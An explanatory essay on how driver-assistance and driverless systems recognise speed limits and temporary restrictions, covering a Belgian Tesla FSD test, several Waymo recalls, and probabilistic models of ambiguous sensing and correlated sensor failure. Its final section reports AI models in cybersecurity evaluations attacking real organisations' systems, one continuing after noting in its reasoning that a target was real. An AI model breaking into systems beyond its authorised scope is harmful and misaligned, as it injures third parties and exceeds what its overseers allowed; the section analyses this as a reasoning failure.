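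The car exceeded 30 km/h on 16 of the 29 sections. Its highest speeds on those 16 sections averaged 44 km/h, as Auto.cz and Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) explain. Some reports and Johanna.be's own summary call this figure the car's average speed, but its true average on those sections was lower. Johanna.be adds that, according to the World Health Organization, a car travelling at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to kill a pedestrian it hits as one travelling at 30. That comparison applies to the car's fastest moments, not to its whole drive through the zone.

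The display was wrong more often than the car exceeded the limit. On about 90% of the sections, it showed a limit higher than the actual one. Often the screen briefly showed that the system had read a 30 km/h sign, then gave 50 km/h as the limit in force. If the display was wrong on 26 sections and the car exceeded the limit on 16, the car kept to 30 km/h on at least ten sections despite displaying the wrong limit. Slower traffic or a narrow street may have kept it slow. Someone who measured only speed would have counted those sections as successes.

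Misreading the sign can't explain a display that shows 30 and then 50. The software may have treated the zone sign as an ordinary one and dropped its limit too early, or it may have given priority to an outdated limit in its map data. Recordings of the screen don't show which happened. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reported that the display changed a few seconds later, with no new sign in between. A test that checked the display only once, just after the sign, could record this as correct, whereas measuring accuracy by distance would catch the error.

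Johanna.be also drove a Citroën C3 with conventional sign recognition along the same routes. According to Autoblog.nl, it recognised every sign and always displayed 30 km/h, so the signs were readable. However, a system that holds the last number it read would also always display 30 km/h as long as it stayed inside 30 km/h zones, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the Citroën decides when a limit ends.

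The Tesla also had trouble with signs that imply a speed limit without showing a number. Belgium marks residential zones, where the limit is 20 km/h, with a picture of people and a house. The car exceeded that limit in 5 of 12 zones, with top speeds averaging about 26 km/h. In two-thirds of the zones it displayed a higher limit, usually 30 or 50. The sign for cycle streets implies a limit of 30 km/h and a ban on overtaking cyclists. The car did not display the correct limit on any of the six cycle streets the group tested, and the driver had to stop several attempts to overtake. Yet the group found the car generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists.

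This was a small test by an advocacy organisation, using one car and one software version on roads the organisation had selected. The whole programme lasted only about 41 hours, from 17:00 on 20 July to 10:00 on 22 July, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. Even if the 29 sections had been a random sample of 30 km/h roads in Brussels, 16 violations would be consistent with a true rate of about 37% to 72%. The test is much better evidence that the failure exists than of how common it is. Johanna.be has published videos of some cases, so regulators can check those themselves.

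The authorities already had a larger test of their own. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Tesla completes Belgium's 5,000-km FSD Supervised local road tests* that Tesla had to complete 5,000 km on Belgian public roads before Flanders decided on approval. That is more than twelve times the distance, but distance alone doesn't show how many 30 km/h zones the car entered.

The Flemish transport ministry replied that the system learns and adapts over time and that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible", Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). RDW, the Dutch authority that first approved the system in Europe, said it would consider the report in its monitoring, according to Emirates 24/7's *Tesla FSD misreads speed limits, exceeds 30 km/h zones and overtakes cyclists*. Future software may well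 do better, but a driver has to supervise the version in the car, whose display Johanna.be compares to "a passenger constantly reassuring the driver that the speed limit is 50 km/h".

### Tesla's own figures

Reuters reported that Tesla released a study in September 2026 concluding that its cars do not speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for the system's approval in Europe, contains an analysis with a similar conclusion. The analysis supports a request to let the car exceed the speed limit it detects when surrounding traffic is faster.

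Tesla took 708 random samples from its European test fleet. In every sample, a function called "vision max speed" had raised the car's maximum above the system-determined limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle nearby was travelling in the same direction. Tesla then excluded low-speed samples, leaving 680. In 98% of these, the car was travelling at or below the median speed of surrounding traffic. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

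Tesla argues that the function corrects for wrongly determined limits. This makes sense for the slip-road sign, since a car that wrongly applies 60 km/h on a motorway is safer if it keeps up with the traffic. But the analysis compares the car with other drivers rather than with the actual limit. If everyone drives through a 30 km/h zone at 45, a Tesla doing 44 counts as a good result. Because the car was already above its system-determined limit in every sample, the analysis can't show how often the car exceeds that limit.

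Tesla's analysis and the Belgian test cover different situations, so they do not contradict each other. Tesla looked only at cars with traffic around them, whereas Johanna.be found that the car exceeded the limit most often on open roads, where it did so on 59% of clearly marked sections. Johanna.be also appears to have switched off Vision max speed. In Brussels, the car usually obeyed the limit on its display, but that limit was too high.

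Tesla's tests on fixed routes come closer to a direct comparison. Between June and November 2025, its drivers repeatedly drove these routes in six European cities, not including Brussels. The car passed 98% of 3,539 tests at digital speed signs, 196 of 199 in "living streets" (the equivalent of Belgium's residential zones) and 649 of 652 in school zones. In Australia, however, a team at the University of Queensland (2026) had to intervene at more than 90% of time-restricted limits, such as those in school zones.

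Some of the difference may come from the roads or the software version, but the scoring could matter just as much. A car failed one of Tesla's tests if the safety driver judged that they had to take over for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. A driver who relied on the screen for the speed limit would have had no reason to take over at 44 km/h while the screen showed a limit of 50.

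## Temporary and time-dependent limits

A map can store a temporary limit if the limit follows a timetable. In the earlier notation, the lookup *M*(*x*) becomes *M*(*x*, *t*), where *t* is the local date and time. Floods and police orders don't follow a timetable, so the car has to detect them itself or receive an alert from someone.

What a car can detect at the scene is usually only part of what it needs to know.

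| Limit | Evidence at the scene | What the car must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Lane closed for roadworks | Cones, signs, an arrow board | Which side of the cones is closed, and where the closure ends |
| Closed ramp | A sign or barrier | Whether the closure is in force now |
| Flooded road | A sheet of water | How deep it is |
| Stopped school bus | Flashing red lights, an extended stop arm | Whether the law applies to traffic on this side of the road |
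| School zone | A sign with hours, sometimes a flashing light | The local time, and whether it is a school day |
| Officer directing traffic | Hand signals | How long the order lasts |

Much of the public evidence on how driverless cars handle these limits comes from Waymo, because US manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA. Such a report starts a recall, which for Waymo normally means a software update rather than a garage visit. The filings often show whether a car failed to recognise the limit or recognised it and responded wrongly.

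### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus that is showing its red lights, unless they are on a separate roadway of a divided highway. This limit applies wherever the bus stops, so a map cannot include it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia did not stop properly for a school bus.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The company had programmed its cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus now sometimes calculated that they were impeding it, and drove on to clear its path while its lights were still flashing. The failure was in the cars' response, since they had begun to yield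 to the bus before the rule against impeding it overrode the rule to stop for it.

The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

By then the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses pick up and drop off children. NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo declined because it considered its software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's proposal would have replaced a limit the car must detect with one it could check against a clock. This would have prevented most violations, whatever their cause, but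 also taken the taxis off the road during busy parts of the day.

The next documented case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Recognition failed in this case, but a person made the final mistake. The car was right to stop at first, and it would have stayed within the law if it had waited for the bus to leave.

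In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents identified in its investigation had happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. The update may still have made incidents less frequent, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while almost a year had passed since. But the update clearly did not deal with every cause, and NHTSA is now trying to identify the others.

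### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove in. The car was in San Antonio during severe weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on higher-speed roads, its cars might slow but not stop for a potentially impassable lane.

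As far as the filing shows, the car recognised the danger but its response failed. The word "potentially" still matters, because a camera can detect the surface of the water but not its depth. The software has to infer the depth from things like submerged kerbs or the wheels of other cars, so it also has to decide what to do when it is unsure.

One way to set that decision is by comparing costs. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep, *C*ₛ the cost of stopping and *C*ₑ the cost of entering deep water. Stopping is the better choice when

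*p* > *C*ₛ/*C*ₑ.

If entering deep water is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water exceeds 0.5%. The threshold is higher on faster roads, where a needless stop is more dangerous because the driver behind may not expect it. Slowing down instead is a poor compromise, since a car that enters deep water slowly can still float away, but the danger of a needless stop could explain why a designer would prefer it on such roads.

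On the day of the incident, Waymo made an interim change to its cars' approved operating conditions, excluding times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It did this by tightening its weather restrictions and changing the maps in its cars. The operator could then impose the limit in advance instead of relying on each car to recognise a flooded road. However, the cars also stay away when the road turns out to be dry, and the method still fails if a road floods where nobody expected it. NHTSA recorded the permanent remedy as still under development and required Waymo to file a description of it.

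### Freeway work zones

Waymo's next recall involved both kinds of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the ramp-closure signs and drove past them. The road authority had planned the closures in advance, so the cars could in principle have had them in memory before setting off.

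The other seven cases happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, after Waymo had improved its handling of closures in response to the Phoenix cases. These cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The filing therefore does not show whether recognition, response or both failed in any particular car.

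Drivers see a row of cones as a continuous barrier, but software that treats each cone as a separate object to steer around will find plenty of room between them. US guidance allows cones along a closed lane to be spaced, in feet, at up to twice the speed limit in mph, which is 130 feet (40 m) on a 65 mph freeway. If a truck drifts towards the car, the software may identify the closed lane as a good place to escape to.

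Twelve of the 13 cases fell on two days, probably because Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car misreads a layout, the next will too. Human drivers make more varied mistakes. A possible advantage of a fleet is that the operator can close a road to all its cars after the first error, but this helps only if the operator notices the error within minutes.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and suspended freeway driving. Its new software was meant to recognise work zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures and give remote staff a larger role if a car entered one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

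The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The department cited three entries into closed construction zones in Burlingame. It also described a Waymo car trying to get round a highway patrol car during a traffic break, in which an officer drives slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass. A traffic break has no cones or signs, so the car has to infer the order from how the patrol car moves.

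Waymo halted freeway service across the United States and filed another recall on 19 November, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported. The company said that none of the incidents had caused a collision or injury. It had not finished a remedy, and it attributed the entries into closed lanes to unusual circumstances, which doesn't establish whether the cars failed to recognize the closures or failed to respond to them correctly. Two rounds of changes in the spring had not solved the problem, plausibly because each dealt with the layouts that had just caused trouble while road crews kept creating new ones.

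### Orders from an officer

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

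The car had recognised the order and at first obeyed it. The failure was in the intermediate rule *h*, which keeps or replaces the limit in memory. A driver who loses sight of an officer for a moment assumes that the order still stands, but it is hard to choose when to stop assuming this. If the car keeps the order until it detects a signal to go, it could wait indefinitely after the officer has left. If it drops the order after a fixed time, it may pull out while the officer is still holding traffic. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash.

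### School zones and the clock

School zone signs usually show the hours when the limit applies, but a car still has to read the small print and know the local time and whether the school is open. Queensland doesn't use daylight saving time but neighbouring New South Wales does, so in summer two school zones a few streets apart, on opposite sides of the border, can start an hour apart by the same satellite clock.

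*We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes how a Tesla Model Y failed to handle such limits. Zuduo Zheng and his colleagues at the University of Queensland used the car with Full Self-Driving every day for more than 100 days. They recorded over 500 events in which the driver had to intervene or the system misinterpreted the road in some important way. Every trip required at least one intervention. At time-restricted limits, the intervention rate was more than 90%.

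In one case the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, hours after the school had closed. The car must have had the lower limit, but it either lacked the hours when that limit applies or did not use them.

Missing a lower temporary limit while it is in force is more dangerous than applying it when it is not. Suppose a school limit applies for four hours a day on 200 days a year, which is 800 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 9%. A car that never applied the limit would be right 91% of the time but wrong whenever children were arriving. Always applying it would be wrong far more often, but the car would only be driving slowly past an empty school. When the time or date is uncertain, the lower limit is therefore the safer guess, although it may annoy the drivers behind.

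The Queensland result is hard to reconcile with Tesla's European tests, in which the car almost never failed at a school zone. Both results depend on how often a driver intervened, so scoring differences can't explain the whole gap. The European limits may have applied all day, in which case the car didn't have to account for the time of day. Zheng doesn't say how many time-restricted limits his team encountered, so the 90% could be based on hundreds of passes or a few dozen. The result comes from one car in one state and is described in a newspaper-style article, but the rate is so high that even a small sample would point to a serious weakness.

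Zheng recommends clearer markings, reliable speed-limit data and signs that road agencies repeat along the road, so that a car gets several chances to read them. Repeating signs would not help a car that reads the speed limit but ignores the hours when it applies.

Unlike the car in Queensland, a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to correct it. NHTSA is considering whether Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. It received a petition on 23 September 2026 and opened a file on it, DP26010, on 9 October. The file covers Model Y and Cybercab vehicles of the 2026 model year. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026), which draws on the agency's summary, puts the number at about 1,000. This estimate may include cars that Tesla has certified in Texas but does not use every day.

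The evidence is thin so far. The petitioner supplied three videos from social media. The file also lists four incidents, none of which involved a crash or an injury. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* attributes one of the four to a report to the agency and three to social media, so the videos and the incidents may overlap. A video that showed the sign, the car's speed and the time of day could establish that the car was speeding, but not whether the software had missed the sign, misjudged the hours or identified the limit correctly and exceeded it. NHTSA can ask Tesla for the internal records that would show which of these happened.

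The file is a review of whether to start an investigation, although several headlines called it a probe. The agency has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or reject it, so a decision is due by 21 January 2027. The petition was still pending on 19 October, according to La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026).

### Information from outside the car

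A controller can also receive a temporary limit from whoever imposed it, rather than recognising it with its own sensors. Road authorities in the United States can publish closures in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange. An entry gives the position of the roadworks, the lanes affected and the start and end times, and can indicate whether those times are confirmed or only planned. In the EU, the national access points that carry permanent speed limits also carry data on closures and roadworks.

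Such a feed could have warned the cars in Phoenix, where the closures were planned, but somebody at the roadside has to keep it current. Suppose a crew closes a lane at 22:00, reports this at 22:20, and cars download the update five minutes later. If one driverless car passes every two minutes, about a dozen will reach the cones without warning. If a crew leaves early and the closure stays in the feed, cars only take an unnecessary detour.

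A transmitter at the roadworks can tell cars about a closure without going through a central database. Motorway operators in Germany and Austria have fitted short-range radios to some of the trailers that close off lanes, and these broadcast the closure to cars that can receive it. If the signal reaches 500 m, a car at 130 km/h gets it about 14 seconds before the trailer, with enough room to stop. The crew keeps the information current by moving the trailer. But the lack of a signal doesn't mean the road is open, because most roadworks have no transmitter and a broken one sends nothing.

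A car should use outside data to supplement its own sensing. Suppose, for illustration, that its cameras miss 5% of closures and a closure feed misses 10%. If the errors are independent, a car that respects closures reported by either source will miss only 0.5%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an unplanned closure, such as one around a crash, is likely to be both missing from the feed and badly marked on the road.

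Emergency officials can also impose temporary geofences. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, an emergency official can send the operator of a driverless fleet a message marking out an area, and the operator then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. A fire crew doesn't have to rely on each car to interpret a hose across the street correctly, but the official who draws the boundary has to update it as the fire moves and lift it afterwards.

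The order can reach a whole fleet at once, but a car travelling at 30 mph covers a mile in two minutes, so it may reach the fire before the order arrives. Until then, the car has only its own sensors to detect that the street is closed. Once the order arrives, the car can comply only if it can determine which side of the boundary it is on.

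## When two places look alike to the sensors

A car may be unable to tell which speed limit applies, however good its software is, because its sensors haven't recorded the information it needs. For example, two streets may look the same even though one is inside a 30 km/h zone and the other is just outside it, where the limit is 50. If a parked van hides the zone sign, a car without a map could record the same sensor data on both streets.

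The argument from such cases runs as follows:

1. A controller chooses its actions using only the history of what its sensors and other inputs have recorded.
2. Two places can produce the same history.
3. The limits at those two places can differ.
4. The controller therefore acts the same way in both, so it either breaks the lower limit in one place or is needlessly strict in the other.

The controller's rule π turns the history *h* into a speed, *v* = π(*h*). Since *h* is the same on both streets, so is *v*. Any speed above 30 km/h breaks the limit inside the zone, and any speed up to 30 km/h is at least 20 km/h slower than necessary outside it.

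A car that always chose 30 would at least be legal on both streets. A safe choice like this exists only if some action is acceptable everywhere the car might be. Heng (2026) proves this in *Global Coherence*, a paper about software agents, but the result applies to any decision-maker. A rule that always picks an acceptable action exists if and only if, for every history, all the situations that could have produced it share at least one acceptable action. If a rule always works, the action it picks for a given history must be acceptable in every situation that fits that history. Conversely, if those situations share an acceptable action, the rule can pick it.

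On the two streets, the acceptable speeds are 0–30 and 0–50 km/h, so any speed up to 30 is acceptable on both. But suppose a car at a newly resurfaced junction with no lane markings can't tell whether it is on the motorway, where traffic makes any speed below 80 km/h unsafe, or on the slip road, where the limit is 60. No speed is acceptable in both places. Choosing at random doesn't solve this either. Heng shows that if *k* situations look alike and each needs a different action, no random choice can guarantee a chance of success above 1/*k*.

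More computing power would not help, because the data do not contain the necessary fact. Heng tested this by asking a language model to work out the current state of a shared setting after several teams had changed it. With the full record, the model solved all 40 tasks. With the last change hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, about as many as guessing would, even with longer reasoning, reviewers or majority votes. Adding one sentence describing the hidden change brought the score back to 40. This was a small experiment by one company, but the mathematical result does not depend on it.

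Designers can sometimes add an action that is acceptable in both places. At the junction, a car with an attentive driver could hand over control. A driverless car would have to slow down gradually with its hazard lights on, which is safer than sudden braking but still leaves a slow vehicle on what may be a motorway.

### What could tell the places apart

A controller can use only its inputs. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (2018), a paper on robots that must avoid unmapped obstacles, includes this limit in its definition of a safe controller, which receives information about its surroundings only through perception. Maps and radio messages are inputs too, so the same limit applies to a controller that uses them. They are useful because they can add a difference between two input histories that would otherwise be identical.

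The most obvious remedy is a longer memory. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers call the problem perceptual aliasing. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes an agent that leaves an office and arrives in one of two places that both look like "hall" but require different actions to reach the printer. If the routes differ, the agent can tell which place it is in by remembering the route it took, just as a car can tell it is inside a 30 km/h zone by remembering the sign.

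But a car cannot remember a sign that the van hid, and what it does remember can be out of date. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of programs that predict the effects of their own actions, notes that history helps distinguish states that look identical but creates another way to fail, for instance when a car misses the sign that ends a zone.

Another early idea was to avoid ambiguous places. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) traces it to work by Whitehead and Ballard in 1991, a year before Chrisman proposed short-term memory. A taxi operator could do this by routing its cars around junctions where they often confuse two roads, though this would mean some detours. Avoiding such a junction is harder for a private car whose owner lives beside it.

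Whether looking again helps depends on the cause of the ambiguity. *Perseus* (2011), a paper on planning with incomplete information, separates noisy readings from cases in which several states give the same reading. Combining more pictures helps with noise but not with a sign hidden behind a van. Driving on may help because the car might pass a repeater sign, but it must still choose a speed in the meantime.

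When a car has a map, two places produce the same history only if the car's position estimates for them also match, as they may for a motorway and its service road. A one-bit signal from outside could indicate which of two limits applies. However, a transmitter beside a motorway also reaches cars on the service road, so the message has to identify the road it applies to, and each car has to determine which road it is on.

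Each of these remedies can remove some cases where two places produce the same history, so whether a case arises depends on both the car's equipment and the road. The rest of the argument holds wherever two such places remain.

### Choosing a speed when the limit is uncertain

Usually the evidence favours one limit without proving it. The designer can then let the car accept a small risk of being wrong. Let *L* be the actual limit. The car may drive at speed *v* only if

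P(*v* > *L* | *h*) ≤ δ,

which means that the probability of exceeding the actual limit, given the whole history, must be no more than δ. Engineers call this a chance constraint. The car takes the highest speed that satisfies it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In a certain city, 10% of streets have a limit of 30 km/h and the rest have a limit of 50. The car's camera reads "30" on 95% of the 30 streets and, by mistake, on 2% of the 50 streets. For 1,000 streets, this gives:

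| Camera result | Streets with a limit of 30 | Streets with a limit of 50 | Probability that the limit is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads "30" | 95 | 18 | 95/113, or 0.84 |
| No such reading | 5 | 882 | 5/887, or about 0.006 |

A reading of "30" raises the probability of a 30 limit from 0.1 to 0.84, so the car has to slow down. Without that reading, the probability falls to about 0.006, which is below δ = 0.01, so the car may drive at 50. It will break the limit on 5 of the 1,000 streets and drive needlessly slowly on 18.

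With δ = 0.001, a probability of 0.006 is too high, so the car must drive at 30 on every street, whatever the camera reads, including the 900 streets where the limit is 50. The designer can only avoid this by getting better evidence, for instance from a camera that misses fewer than about 0.9% of the 30 streets instead of 5%.

The figure of 0.006 is an average over all streets without a reading. On the 30 streets, the car still breaks the limit 5% of the time. If a hedge permanently hides one sign, the car will break the limit on that street every time it passes and still satisfy the constraint on average.

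The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. In Brussels, where the general limit is 30, a car might start from 0.8 instead of 0.1. With the same camera and no reading, the chance that the limit is 30 would then be 17%. A car that used the first city's figure in Brussels would greatly underestimate this chance, so even this calculation requires a rough idea of where the car is.

Real cameras can miss many more signs than the camera in the example does. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested a system on 39 speed-limit signs in American construction zones. Its readings were correct 95% of the time, but it recognised only 54% of the signs and had particular trouble in night-time rain and heavy fog. If the camera in the example also missed 46% of signs, the probability that the limit is 30 when the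 camera gives no reading would be 5%, which is too high even for δ = 0.01.

The system recognised at least one sign in nine of the ten test drives. If a car had a 10% chance of missing every sign on a street, the probability after no reading would be about 1.1%, still slightly too high. Ten drives are too few to establish such a rate, but the comparison shows how much repeated signs can help. The developers favoured reliable readings over finding every sign, so the system brakes needlessly less often but misses more limits.

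A small δ for each street can add up to a large risk over a journey. If a car uses its full allowance of 0.01 on each of 100 streets and the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of breaking at least one limit. The constraint also treats driving at 31 km/h in a 30 km/h zone the same as driving at 50 km/h, unless the designer adds a separate, stricter bound for large excesses.

### What strictness costs in simulation

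In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use a similar constraint in a runtime filter, a separate component that checks each action the controller proposes. The filter allows an action only if the probability that it is safe, given the history, is at least β, so 1 − β corresponds to δ. They assume that engineers know how the machine moves but must use a limited set of labelled examples to estimate how often its perception is wrong.

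In one simulation, a robot has to cross a 7-by-7 grid without hitting an obstacle. Its sensors give only three readings for 50 possible states, which makes many places look alike. The table shows the results when the filters were set to allow as few failures as possible. "Stuck" means that the filter blocked every action.

| What the filter uses | Failed | Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Current reading only | 1–2% | 98–99% |
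| History, with sensor error rates treated as exact | 16% | 52% |
| History, with a range for each sensor error rate | 6% | 80% |

Without memory, the filter avoided collisions mostly by keeping the robot still. Using history let more robots finish, but allowing for uncertainty about the error rates cut the share that finished from 32% to 14%. In another simulation, where the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the readings almost identified the state. With each filter at its best settings, about 97–99% of those runs finished safely without getting stuck. Ambiguous readings therefore seem to explain much of the failure to finish in the robot simulation.

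The guarantee also weakens over time. If every permitted action is safe with probability at least 0.95, and a safe action always keeps the robot out of danger, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 25 steps is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. Actual performance can be much better than this lower bound. Getting stuck is harmless for a robot on a grid but might be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

### Combining the map and the camera

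Speed assistance systems combine a map with a camera because the two usually fail for different reasons. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) describes this idea, and its own camera system missed about 10% of signs.

Suppose the worked example also includes a map, which wrongly gives 50 for 2% of the 30 streets and 30 for 1% of the 50 streets. If map and camera errors are independent, the probabilities of a 30 limit are as follows.

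| Map | Camera | Probability that the limit is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reads "30" | 0.998 |
| 30 | No such reading | 0.36 |
| 50 | Reads "30" | 0.10 |
| 50 | No such reading | 0.0001 |

When neither source indicates 30, the car can now drive at 50 even with δ = 0.001, which it could not do with the camera alone. When the sources disagree, 50 is the more probable limit in both cases, but the chance of 30 is still far above δ. The car must therefore slow down, even though this will usually prove unnecessary. In this example, the chance constraint gives the same answer as the much simpler rule of taking the lower value.

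With the camera alone and δ = 0.01, the car broke the limit on 5 streets in 1,000 and slowed needlessly on 18. Taking the lower of the two values reduces the violations to 1 street in 10,000 but raises the needless slowing to about 27 streets in 1,000. A third source would add its own false alarms. On a city street, needless slowing may add only seconds to the trip, since driving 500 m at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes 24 seconds longer.

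The rule does much worse if the software applies an exit's 60 km/h sign to the motorway. The lower value is then 60, even if the map correctly gives 120. If the car then brakes at 3 m/s², a driver following one second behind who doesn't brake would hit it in less than five seconds. A designer could make the car ease off the accelerator and wait for more evidence when the two values are far apart, but a car that really was on the slip road would then stay above the limit for longer.

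### When both sources fail together

Multiplying the error rates of the map and the camera makes sense only if their errors are independent, and a common cause can make both fail at once. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) reports this happening when a car left an 80 km/h road by an exit lane with a limit of 50. The camera read the 80 sign on the main road to the left, while the software could place the car on the main road and retrieve 80 from the map. Both sources then gave the same wrong limit, so no weighting of one against the other could produce the right answer.

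Bargeton and colleagues addressed this by also using the camera to detect lane changes. The software ignored the exit's 50 sign unless the car then moved into the exit lane. While the car was in that lane, the software accepted lower limits but not higher ones, so it rejected the 80. It went back to the map's limit only if the current one was old and no nearby road had a different limit. This worked in the few typical situations they tried, which are too few to estimate an error rate. If the lane detector wrongly places a car in the exit lane, the rule against higher limits could hold it at 50 on the main road.

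Even a rare shared cause of failure can undo most of the benefit of a second source. In the worked example, the map and camera both miss a 30 limit on 0.1% of the 30 streets if their errors are independent. If a shared cause makes both fail on another 1% of those streets, joint failures become about 11 times as common. The probability of a 30 limit when neither source indicates one rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0013. That exceeds δ = 0.001, so a car with that threshold would have to go back to driving at 30 everywhere.

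For two systems with the same small error rate *p*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a simple formula for the probability that both fail:

*p*(both) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²,

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each system fails once in 1,000 cases and the errors are independent, both fail once in a million. With a correlation of only 0.01, both fail about 11 times in a million. However small *p* becomes, a second system then cannot reduce failures by more than a factor of 100.

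Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations when they trained pairs of small neural networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. When the two networks learned from the same pictures, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 on the letters and about 0.74 on the photographs. Training them on separate pictures reduced this to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the network design made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.58, one network would misclassify more than half of the pictures that the other got wrong, because some pictures are hard to classify.

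These were simple tasks, and a map and a camera should have less in common than two networks looking at the same picture. When the team gave networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits, the correlation fell further, but not enough for the networks to count as independent.

Using different kinds of sensor doesn't remove every common cause either. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists faults that can affect cameras, lidar and radar alike, such as errors in the software that timestamps measurements, or vibration that shifts the sensors relative to one another. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between the sensors' errors is low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly, which redundancy was supposed to avoid.

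### Software agents that reached live systems

The same problem can arise without roads or cameras. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's AI models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

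The models' task was to attack targets inside the test, but attacking anything outside it would be a break-in, so they had to determine whether a target was part of the test. Test designers often deliberately make simulated targets realistic, so a target's realism was very little evidence that it was real. The false statement about internet access also wrongly suggested that the models were still inside the test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached real organisations, and it describes how three models interpreted their surroundings.

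Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7, and all four involved the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional target. In each run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet and noted that its plan would then be a real attack. It decided it was in a simulation because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and because the computers showed the year as 2026. It never revisited that conclusion and interpreted later signs of real activity as part of the exercise. The third model, an internal research version, also treated real systems as simulated for most of its run. It stopped after noticing that the computer it had entered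 belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the test.

In these cases, the two situations looked alike at first, but later evidence distinguished them, and one model used that evidence. The Mythos case is closer to the Brussels example, in which a wrong starting probability leads to the wrong conclusion. If a model starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability that its targets are real, evidence that is 100 times as likely if they are real as if they are not raises that probability only to about 1%. A model that chose the more probable explanation would continue, but one that required the probability of real targets to stay below 0.1% would stop.

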